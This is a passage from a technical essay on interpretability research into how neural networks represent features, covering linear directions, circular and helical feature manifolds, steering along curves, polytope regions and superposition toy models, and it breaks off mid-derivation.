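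This is a case of implicit bias, which *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes as a preference among solutions that comes from the objective and the algorithm rather than from an added penalty. Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine between the word differences tends to 1 as training continues. If training also moves the context vectors, and the starting vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, the difference between the two contexts lines up with the word differences too.

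In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. The paper also compares differences between the context vectors of translated sentences in LLaMA-2 with differences between words. The French–Spanish sentence difference aligned best with word differences for similar concepts. The alignment was much weaker than in the simulations, and the paper attributes this partly to the complexity of language and partly to concepts that may not fit in one dimension.

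Although they conclude that linear structure is not specific to any architecture, their proof relies on an architectural choice, the dot product between context and word that feeds the softmax. The proof contains no attention heads or MLP blocks. Its model keeps a vector for each context in a lookup table, where training can change it freely, whereas a transformer has to compute that vector through all its layers. The proof covers only the last layer because only that layer's vector enters the dot product. A vector from a middle layer passes through more attention heads and neurons before it affects any probability, so the argument has no $f \cdot g$ to start from. The network could in principle represent gender nonlinearly until the last layer and make it linear there.

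### How alignment changes during training

The proof by Jiang and colleagues describes a limit in which all the difference vectors for a concept are parallel. Networks seldom reach this limit in practice, and the vectors' alignment can rise and then fall during training. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) set out to describe how alignment changes throughout training.

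Their example has two concepts, shape and colour. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference for blue shapes. The abstraction score, a measure that neuroscientists also use, is the cosine between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}.$$

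A score of 1 means that shape has the same direction regardless of colour, as Park et al. and Jiang et al. require. A score of $-1$ means that the direction reverses when the colour changes.

The score matters to anyone who trains a probe in one setting and uses it in another. Suppose a probe is trained to classify shape using only red examples, and blue squares and circles lie four standard deviations apart. Under a Gaussian approximation, the probe misclassifies about 2% of blue shapes if $\alpha = 1$ and 9% if $\alpha = 0.67$.

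What determines $\alpha$? Any vector that depends on shape $s = \pm 1$ and colour $c = \pm 1$ has the form

$$y = g_0 + s\,g_S + c\,g_C + sc\,g_{SC}.$$

The last term is an interaction, the part of the effect of shape that depends on colour. The difference between square and circle is $2(g_S + g_{SC})$ for red and $2(g_S - g_{SC})$ for blue. If $g_S$ and $g_{SC}$ are orthogonal, the cosine between these is $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$, where $\nu = \|g_{SC}\|^2 / \|g_S\|^2$. So $\nu$ compares the inconsistent part of the shape effect with the consistent part. The data come with two such numbers, $\nu_x$ for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the outputs that the network has to produce. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that the score ends at

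$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

If $\nu_x = 0.4$ and $\nu_y = 0.1$, the raw inputs have a score of 0.43 and the targets 0.82. The product of the two $\nu$ values is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, so the hidden layer ends at a score of $0.8/1.2 \approx 0.67$. If either $\nu$ is zero, the hidden layer's score reaches 1, so an ordinary classifier with clean labels for shape should end up with a perfect shape direction. Next-token prediction has noisier targets, because the next word in a text is only one of several that could have followed.

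The square root comes from the way the two patterns grow. Under the paper's assumptions, the strength $\lambda_m$ of each pattern in the hidden layer follows its own equation,

$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = \frac{k_m \lambda_m}{(1 + \gamma\lambda_m)^2},$$

where $k_m$ is proportional to the pattern's strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets, and $\gamma$ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is smaller. Early in training $\lambda_m$ is tiny and grows exponentially, so a pattern with a larger $k_m$ pulls far ahead. Later the denominator dominates and $\lambda_m$ grows only like $\sqrt{k_m t}$. The interaction then catches up until its ratio to the shape pattern settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}$.

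This also explains why the score rises and then falls. When $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1, shape dominates early in training and the score overshoots its final value. Smaller initial weights prolong the exponential phase and bring the peak closer to 1, but they don't change the final score. If the initial weights are very small, the score stays near perfect alignment for so long that a training run of normal length could end before the decline begins, so a direction that looks like a settled property of the network may be temporary.

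The targets matter more, relative to the inputs, in deeper networks. With $L$ hidden layers, $\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$ replaces the square root for the last hidden layer, so the data above give 0.75 with three hidden layers. The score improves with depth if the targets are more consistent than the inputs and gets worse if they are less consistent.

Yang and colleagues extended the theory to non-linear networks with one very wide hidden layer. With an S-shaped activation function, these networks stay close to the linear law. With ReLU, the outcome depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and clean targets no longer guarantee a score of 1. If the interaction dominates the inputs strongly enough, the score approaches $-1$. They also proved that, for both functions, a concept's alignment is at least as good just before the function as just after it.

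Small convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes showed the predicted trends for depth and initial scale. In large models, the effect of the activation function was tested by replacing it with the identity in the MLP block just before the measured layer. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, the shape score rose or held steady at every layer. In Gemma 4, a language model, the score rose for all 18 translation concepts tested, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. For 17 of them, the accuracy of a transferred probe improved or stayed the same, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

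These are good tests of the result about activation functions. The law for the final score is harder to test in a large model, because that requires measuring $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$, and it isn't obvious what the targets of a middle layer are. The exact solutions also require symmetric data and output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden layer. The paper lists the extension to deep non-linear networks as a main difficulty.

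### How often must two words meet?

None of these derivations gives a figure for how much data a linear representation needs. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured this for 24 factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. They took the activation $s$ for the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer and approximated the rest of the model's computation with a single affine map $Ws + b$, estimated from eight examples. They used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". They treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of these edits worked.

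The training data of all three models were public, so the researchers could count how often each subject and object appeared together. On average, the pairs in a relation had to co-occur about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B before the relation was reliably linear. In the two OLMo models, for which earlier snapshots were available, the stage of training at which the pairs reached this threshold didn't matter. The success of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

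The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. OLMo-7B got 84% of these pairs right when given a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked, and each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model can evidently recall many of these facts without having one linear map that covers them.

The study is correlational, and models also recall frequent facts best, so frequency may not be the direct cause. Testing this would require training the same model on texts with the counts changed. "Linear" is also a weaker claim here than in the theories above. The matrix $W$ can move each country in a different direction to reach its capital, so a linear relation need not have a single "capital of" vector.

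### The middle layers

Merullo and colleagues start from a middle layer, where most of the theory above doesn't apply and where the evidence for directions is strongest. Lee and colleagues list studies of sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness in which probes or steering worked best around the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer was best. Many known non-linear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer, where the proofs predict directions.

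In the deep linear networks of Yang and colleagues, the abstraction score changes steadily from its value in the inputs to its value in the last hidden layer, so it can rise or fall with depth but can't peak in the middle layers. A peak would presumably have to come from the non-linear parts of a network, or from a difference between what probes measure and what the abstraction score measures. Researchers have proposed reasons why middle layers give better general-purpose representations, but Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why those representations should be more linear.

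The architectural argument applies to the middle layers, since each later block begins by reading the residual stream through a linear map, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Part of the pattern might even come from how people search for features. The essay on almost-linear networks raises the possibility that people find linear features because those are the ones they can recognise, and miss the rest. Probing results are vulnerable to this bias because a linear probe can't estimate how much structure it misses. Steering results are less vulnerable, since a vector that reliably changes a model's output must affect something the model uses.

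## When is a single direction the wrong description?

Researchers have found two kinds of structure that one direction per feature doesn't describe well. The values of a feature may lie along a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, so no fixed vector leads from each value to the next. A network may also respond to the same direction differently in different parts of the space, so regions might be a better unit of analysis than directions.

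### Days of the week on a circle

Sunday comes just before Monday, so a network that placed the days of the week along a line would put two neighbours at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days in order around one circle and the months around another. They found the circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many dictionary entries that point in similar directions, so they grouped similar entries and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed.

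Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A circle's two coordinates, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, are not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0. Real activations never meet the definition exactly, so the team scored how close each group came to meeting it. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and the months 28th. The team could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and they don't know whether features like these are rare or just hard to recognise.

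To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. The researchers then moved the circular part of the activation on the word "Monday" to the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Averaging the rest removes any other information about the day, so the experiment shows that the circle is enough for the task, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

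### Character counts, beliefs and an onion

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text, a quantity with many more values than the day of the week or the month. The model needs this number to predict line breaks in fixed-width text, although its input is tokens rather than characters. It represents the count as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Attention heads twist the curve to compare the count with the line width, and a later layer can then use a linear boundary to determine whether the next word fits. The researchers confirmed this account by intervening on the activations, and also constructed character sequences that disrupt the count.

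In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a helix accounts for 69% of the variance in the relevant activations for character counts between 20 and 150. Fine-tuning a model on line breaking raised this only to 73% and left an average error of 4.6 characters. Fine-tuning the activations to match an ideal helix raised it to 93%, but the average error was larger, at 7.3 characters. Using an evenly spaced straight line as the target gave an error of 8.4. The helix therefore seems to be a better description than the line, but the model can improve a great deal at the task without its activations becoming much more helical.

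Belief-state geometry concerns a different kind of quantity. Suppose a process moves at random between three hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can keep a belief $b$, a list of the three states' probabilities. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ik}},$$

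where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting $x$. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the beliefs that different token sequences produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next token of such a process and found that a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle recovered the fractal. One direction can't record a point in a triangle. The network also keeps beliefs apart when they give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones.

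This evidence comes from reading activations in what Engels and colleagues call a toy setting. Sarfati and colleagues (2026) later provided causal evidence by intervening along curves that represent beliefs in language models.

In all these cases the feature still has a small subspace to itself. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) report an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to memorise and repeat sequences. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored every token in the same space and marked each token's position by the magnitude of its representation.

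A decimal number works similarly. In 371, each digit's position determines its power of ten, and you can't read the 7 with a dot product because you have to remove the 300 first. The paper calls this an onion representation, since you have to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones. Common causal methods would miss it because they swap the contents of a linear subspace. The team instead learned the scale for each position and used it to replace one stored token with another. Networks with 128 units or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position, so networks may learn onion representations only when they have too few units for separate subspaces.

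### Why the months form a circle

Counts of how often words appear together can produce a circle even without a transformer. In text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly at all on which months they are. Karkada and colleagues start from this regularity, which they call translation symmetry.

Word vectors, as in the derivations of analogies, have dot products that approximate a table of pointwise mutual information. Place month $i$ at the angle $\theta_i = 2\pi i/12$ and suppose, for simplicity, that the table entry for two months is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours then score 0.87 and opposite months $-1$. A school identity gives

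$$\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j,$$

so the vectors $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ reproduce the table exactly, and they lie on a circle.

Any other pattern that depends only on the gap is a sum of such cosines, some of which run through several cycles a year. The general solution is

$$v_i = (a_1\cos\theta_i,\; a_1\sin\theta_i,\; a_2\cos 2\theta_i,\; a_2\sin 2\theta_i,\; \dots).$$

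In real text, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them, so $a_n^2$ is proportional to $1/(1 + \pi^2\sigma^2 n^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the range of the association in half-years. If $\sigma = 1$, the second circle has about half the radius of the first, and the third has about a third. The two strongest dimensions therefore show a plain circle, and the others add the ripples that researchers see in three-dimensional plots.

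Historical years don't repeat, but by the same reasoning they also lie on a curve. Translation symmetry makes every word's association with itself equally strong, so with enough dimensions all the vectors have equal length and lie on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so three or more years can't all lie on the same line. A linear probe can still estimate dates and latitudes from such curved representations, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a steady slope. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error shrinks as the probe uses more of the waves.

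The circle survives deletions from the table for the same reason the analogies do. When the team deleted every month–month entry from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle based on their entries with other words (the team left out "May", which is too ambiguous). "Ski" is still associated with December and "beach" with August, and the deletion removes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. But the proofs cover only word vectors. The theory doesn't explain why the months become more circular from layer to layer in a language model when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

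Modell and colleagues (2025) give a more general account, which starts from a continuous correspondence between a concept's values and points in activation space, and relates similarity between activations to distance between values. Two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 satisfy $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v$. If their similarity $u \cdot v$ is about $1 - c\delta^2$ for values a small distance $\delta$ apart, then $\|u - v\| \approx \sqrt{2c}\,\delta$. Adding up these small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance between values. On a circle of months, January is six times as far from July as from February along the circle, but only 3.9 times as far in a straight line.

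### Steering along the curve

If distance along the curve is what matters, perhaps steering should follow the curve too. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each possible answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for people's ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

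They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line. At each step they measured how far the model's output was from the curve of ordinary outputs.

| Task | Average distance, steering along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

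Steering along the curve took the model through the days in order. Steering along the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. A search for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs found a path closer to the activation curve than to the straight line. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

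The straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations, so the straight one works just as well if the only goal is to turn Tuesday into Friday. The difference matters at intermediate steering strengths, and only if the curve bends enough. In tests on artificial manifolds, *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that linear steering broke down once the curvature passed a certain level, while a curved method stayed stable. For a language model's personas, *PersonaManifold* (2026) finds that the two paths nearly coincide wherever the manifold is locally flat. A single direction can therefore describe a short stretch of a feature well even when it doesn't fit the whole feature.

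### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the positions between the seven days on the circle have meaning, which fitting a curve through seven points doesn't show by itself. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards Monday and "very late" shifted it towards Wednesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced this shift, but it was small. The hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved the activation about as much. Steering the day halfway to its neighbour in a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside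 the circle changed it by one to two hours.

They also tested whether the gaps represent doubt. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. Ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. The preceding words shifted the whole circle, and once they subtracted that shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

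The smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found depends on where they intervened. They changed activations at layer 28 of 32, where small changes pass almost directly into the output probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and switched quickly between days. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to form a circle. This fits the explanation from word statistics, which derives positions only for words that occur in text, so there is no position between "Monday" and "Tuesday". Weekdays may be a special case, however, because features such as character count and colour have real intermediate values. Gupta's team did not test those features.

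A model can read the month from the circle, as Engels and colleagues found, but this doesn't explain how the model adds. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, not by rotating August halfway round the circle. They copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered "February" about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. In the reverse experiment, activations from month questions made an ordinary addition prompt produce the sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), in over 60% of cases. The circular form of the answer appeared only after the model had computed the sum. The addition also involves circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather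 than months.

A shape that a researcher finds while looking for one concept may belong to a related quantity instead. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the final 1 depends only on $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a probe for the last digit may be picking up the geometry of the partial product. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) removed such related quantities from the activations of three models and checked whether the evidence for each shape increased. By this test, 81% of 1,330 shapes were inherited from a related quantity. Only 46 passed all four of the paper's tests, which checked whether the concept is readable, what shape it has, whether the shape belongs to it and whether changing the shape affects the output. The test for inheritance is strict, since a digit that depends entirely on one partial product is likely to fail it. Inherited shapes affected the output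 about as often as shapes that belonged to the concept itself.

### A wider hypothesis and its price

None of these curves has to overturn the linear representation hypothesis in every form. A circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say that the features they found are linear in one sense and non-linear in another. They replace the sum of feature directions with

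$$h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + V_3 f_3 + \dots,$$

where each $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a circle, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. This keeps addition, the part of the hypothesis that Olah cares about more, and gives up one-dimensionality. The strong form of the hypothesis fails, but this version covers days, character counts and beliefs. It doesn't cover the onion, where the tokens at different positions share one space.

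Allowing a feature to span several dimensions makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional affine subspace, so finding a subspace that contains the seven days of the week is not evidence by itself. The claim is informative only if the subspace has few dimensions, and researchers need to set that limit in advance. They also need a rule for deciding when several dimensions make up one feature. Engels and colleagues give a rule that depends only on the statistical distribution of the coordinates, so it would not distinguish between two networks that use the same distribution in different ways.

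The simplest way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector, but when the days of the week lie on a circle, no single vector moves every day forward by one. If Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1 and the other days are evenly spaced, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$, which is 1.76 times as far from the centre as any day and slightly back towards Wednesday. Advancing every day by one takes a rotation, which requires knowing the circle's plane and centre.

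Sparse autoencoders become harder to interpret too, because each dictionary entry covers only one part of a curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a manifold that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The autoencoder's entries for it had labels such as words beginning with "Port", the word "Horde" in fantasy games, and terms about statistical correlation. Someone who read these labels one at a time would be unlikely to think of rhyme.

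### Regions instead of directions

A feature manifold changes the shape of a feature but leaves open whether the network treats all of activation space alike. Black and colleagues doubted that it does when they proposed the polytope lens in 2022. Consider a layer of three ReLU neurons that reads a point $(x, y)$ and computes

$$a_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad a_2 = \max(0, y), \qquad a_3 = \max(0,\, 1 - x - y).$$

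Each neuron switches on or off at a line, and the three lines divide the plane into seven regions, one for each on–off pattern that occurs. The eighth pattern, with all three neurons off, is impossible because $x$ and $y$ would both have to be zero or less and still add up to at least 1.

Suppose that the next layer adds up the three outputs. In the triangle where all three neurons are on, the total is $x + y + (1 - x - y) = 1$, so moving the point in the direction $(1, 1)$ changes nothing. In the neighbouring region where only $a_3$ is off, the total is $x + y$, and the same move raises it by 2. Within each region the network is a single affine map and a direction has a constant effect, but that effect can change at the border. (These regions are a different matter from the polytope-shaped arrangements that feature directions themselves can form in small models.)

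A ReLU network divides its activation space into regions, and the later layers apply a single affine map within each one. Crossing a border between regions usually switches one neuron on or off, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar maps. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby regions. Black and colleagues proposed using groups of nearby regions as the unit of meaning, partly because a small enough region should have only one meaning, while a direction can have several.

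"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tested the idea on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most clusters of nearby activations had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. This held even when the clustering used only the list of which neurons were on, although that list still reveals a good deal about where the activation lies. The paper also counted the polytope borders between the activations of pairs of images. For a given distance, there were more borders between activations from different classes than between activations from the same class. The difference was small, but it became more reliable in later layers.

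Two other results in "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" were less favourable to the polytope lens. A standard factorisation method extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2, and these were mostly consistent in meaning even though they crossed many regions. Scaling up an activation often changed InceptionV1's classification, as the polytope lens predicts, but the changes came far from the origin, where there were few borders between regions. Nearby activations would also have similar meanings under almost any theory, so the clusters are weak evidence for regions in particular.

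The number of regions is a practical obstacle. On a plane, $N$ neurons produce up to $1 + N + N(N-1)/2$ regions, and a layer of 500 neurons that reads a 500-dimensional space can produce $2^{500}$. Many language models use smooth activation functions, which have no exact border between on and off, so researchers have to replace each region with a weighted blend. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Rescaling keeps a direction the same but can push an activation across a border, so training should tend to produce features that are directions.

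The most serious problem is that a list of regions doesn't show what different regions have in common. The activations for a sunny photograph of a duck and a sunny photograph of a car may fall in distant regions. If "sunny" is a direction, both activations contain it, and you could add it to the activation for a photograph of a dog. Clustering assigns each photograph to one group and doesn't separate "sunny" from "duck". Black and colleagues acknowledged that they had no method for separating such features, and suggested looking for directions among the on–off patterns.

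Walker and colleagues (2025) propose a related idea, the centroid affinity hypothesis. They summarise the affine map in each region by a vector, its centroid, which is the sum of the rows of the map's matrix. In the three-neuron example, the centroid is $(0, 0)$ for the triangle and $(1, 1)$ for the neighbouring region, which reflects how differently the two respond. Regions with related centroids have something definite in common, and researchers can apply sparse autoencoders to centroids as well as to activations. Lee and colleagues list this work, with its evidence from DINOv2 and GPT-2 Large, among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. In a sense, though, it still looks for linear structure, but in the maps instead of the activations.

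Other researchers still describe regions, but not as exact polytopes. Janiak and colleagues (2024) found areas of the residual stream where small changes hardly affect a transformer's output, with sharp transitions between them. These areas appear to be much larger than polytopes, and prompts with similar meanings tend to share one. The seven weekday states look like such areas. Gupta and colleagues caution that no one yet knows what causes the areas, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a model normally produces.

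## How can a layer store more features than it has dimensions?

A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents more than 500 features there, some of the directions must overlap, and a dot product that reads one feature also picks up part of the features that overlap with it. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) showed how a small network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them most of the time. This requires features that are rarely active and a non-linear step that removes most of the interference.

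### Compression with and without a ReLU

The toy model in that paper starts from a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, which stand for the neurons of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is smaller than $n$, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

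$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. If the column is zero, the model does not represent the feature. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error between $x'$ and $x$, with each feature's error weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenters choose.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

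The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length 1. The second is the penalty for interference, and in a linear model it always outweighs the benefit of representing more than $d$ features. So the best solution gives the $d$ most important features a dimension each and drops the rest.

The ReLU removes some of the interference. Suppose only feature $i$ is active, with strength 1. The output for another feature $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)$, which is zero if the dot product is negative and the bias isn't positive. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the outputs for active features. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs on which several features are active at once. Such inputs are uncommon if every feature is rare.

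Elhage and colleagues trained small models to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the model kept the five most important ones at right angles to each other. On sparser data, the less important features began to share dimensions in opposite pairs, and on very sparse data all the features overlapped.

### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case by hand. Two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each 1 (active) with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The code stores them in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and reads them back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

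| $f_1, f_2$ | $h$ | Reading of $f_1$ | Reading of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If $p$ is 1%, both features are active on 1 input in 10,000. A code that stored $f_1$ perfectly and always output 0 for $f_2$ would be wrong on 1 input in 100. The shared code gets both features wrong when it fails, so its expected squared error is $2p^2 = 0.0002$, compared with $p = 0.01$ for the code that drops $f_2$.

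A linear readout can't recover the features accurately from this code. If its estimate of $f_1$ rises by 1 as $h$ goes from 0 to 1, the estimate must also fall by 1 as $h$ goes from 0 to −1, where $f_1$ is absent rather than negative. The best linear readout explains half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains 99% of it at $p = 1\%$. A poor score from a linear probe here would therefore not show that the feature was missing.

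### Shared, alone or dropped

Now suppose that an error on $f_2$ costs $v$ times as much as an error on $f_1$. Dropping $f_2$ costs $vp$ on average, dropping $f_1$ costs $p$, and sharing the dimension costs $(1+v)p^2$. Sharing is therefore the cheapest of the three when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < v < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p = 1\%$ this covers every $v$ from 1/99 to 99. At $p = 30\%$ it covers only 0.43 to 2.3, and at 50% it covers no values. Below the range the best code drops $f_2$, and above it the best code stores only $f_2$.

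This is a phase diagram like the ones that physicists draw for ice, water and steam, with sparsity and importance in place of temperature and pressure. Elhage and colleagues mapped it by training ten models at each of many points, with features of continuous strength, and found the same three regions. The borders are sharp because the cost formulas cross there. A tiny change in $v$ can switch the best weights from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$ with nothing in between. (These are jumps between models trained on different data. Jumps during a single training run are a separate subject.)

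The list of candidate codes was incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for the version without a bias and found another solution. When both features are important and often active, both weights can be about 0.71 with the same sign, so the model outputs the average of the two features for each one.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

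With more dimensions, the overlapping directions form regular shapes. In a plane, for example, three unit vectors can point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, the readings are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the ReLU turns them into $(1, 0, 0)$. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error as long as no two are active together.

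To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality, which works out as

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\|W_i\|^4 + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature orthogonal to all others has a dimensionality of 1. For directions of length 1, the formula reduces to 1 divided by 1 plus the squared overlaps, and the common shapes give these values:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Squared overlaps with the others | $D_i$ |
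|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

In each shape, the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions the shape occupies. In models trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at these fractions instead of spreading out evenly, and pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Different shapes occupied subspaces at right angles, so a feature in one triangle did not interfere with a feature in another.

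The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to place electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible. They also depend on how often each feature occurs. When five features formed a pentagon in a plane, making one rarer pulled the others towards it. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the model no longer represented the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the shapes were partly an artifact of the toy model.

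### When is half a dimension worth having?

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity, and proves that the capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. When the loss is as low as possible, a little more capacity would lower it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if its benefit from extra capacity would still be above this shared level with a full dimension, and it gets no capacity if its benefit would be below that level even when it has none.

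Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns. If the second half of a dimension were worth more than the first, it would be better to give one feature a whole dimension than to give two features half each. To find out when returns diminish, they analysed a network that tries to reproduce $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ using fewer squared terms than there are features. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

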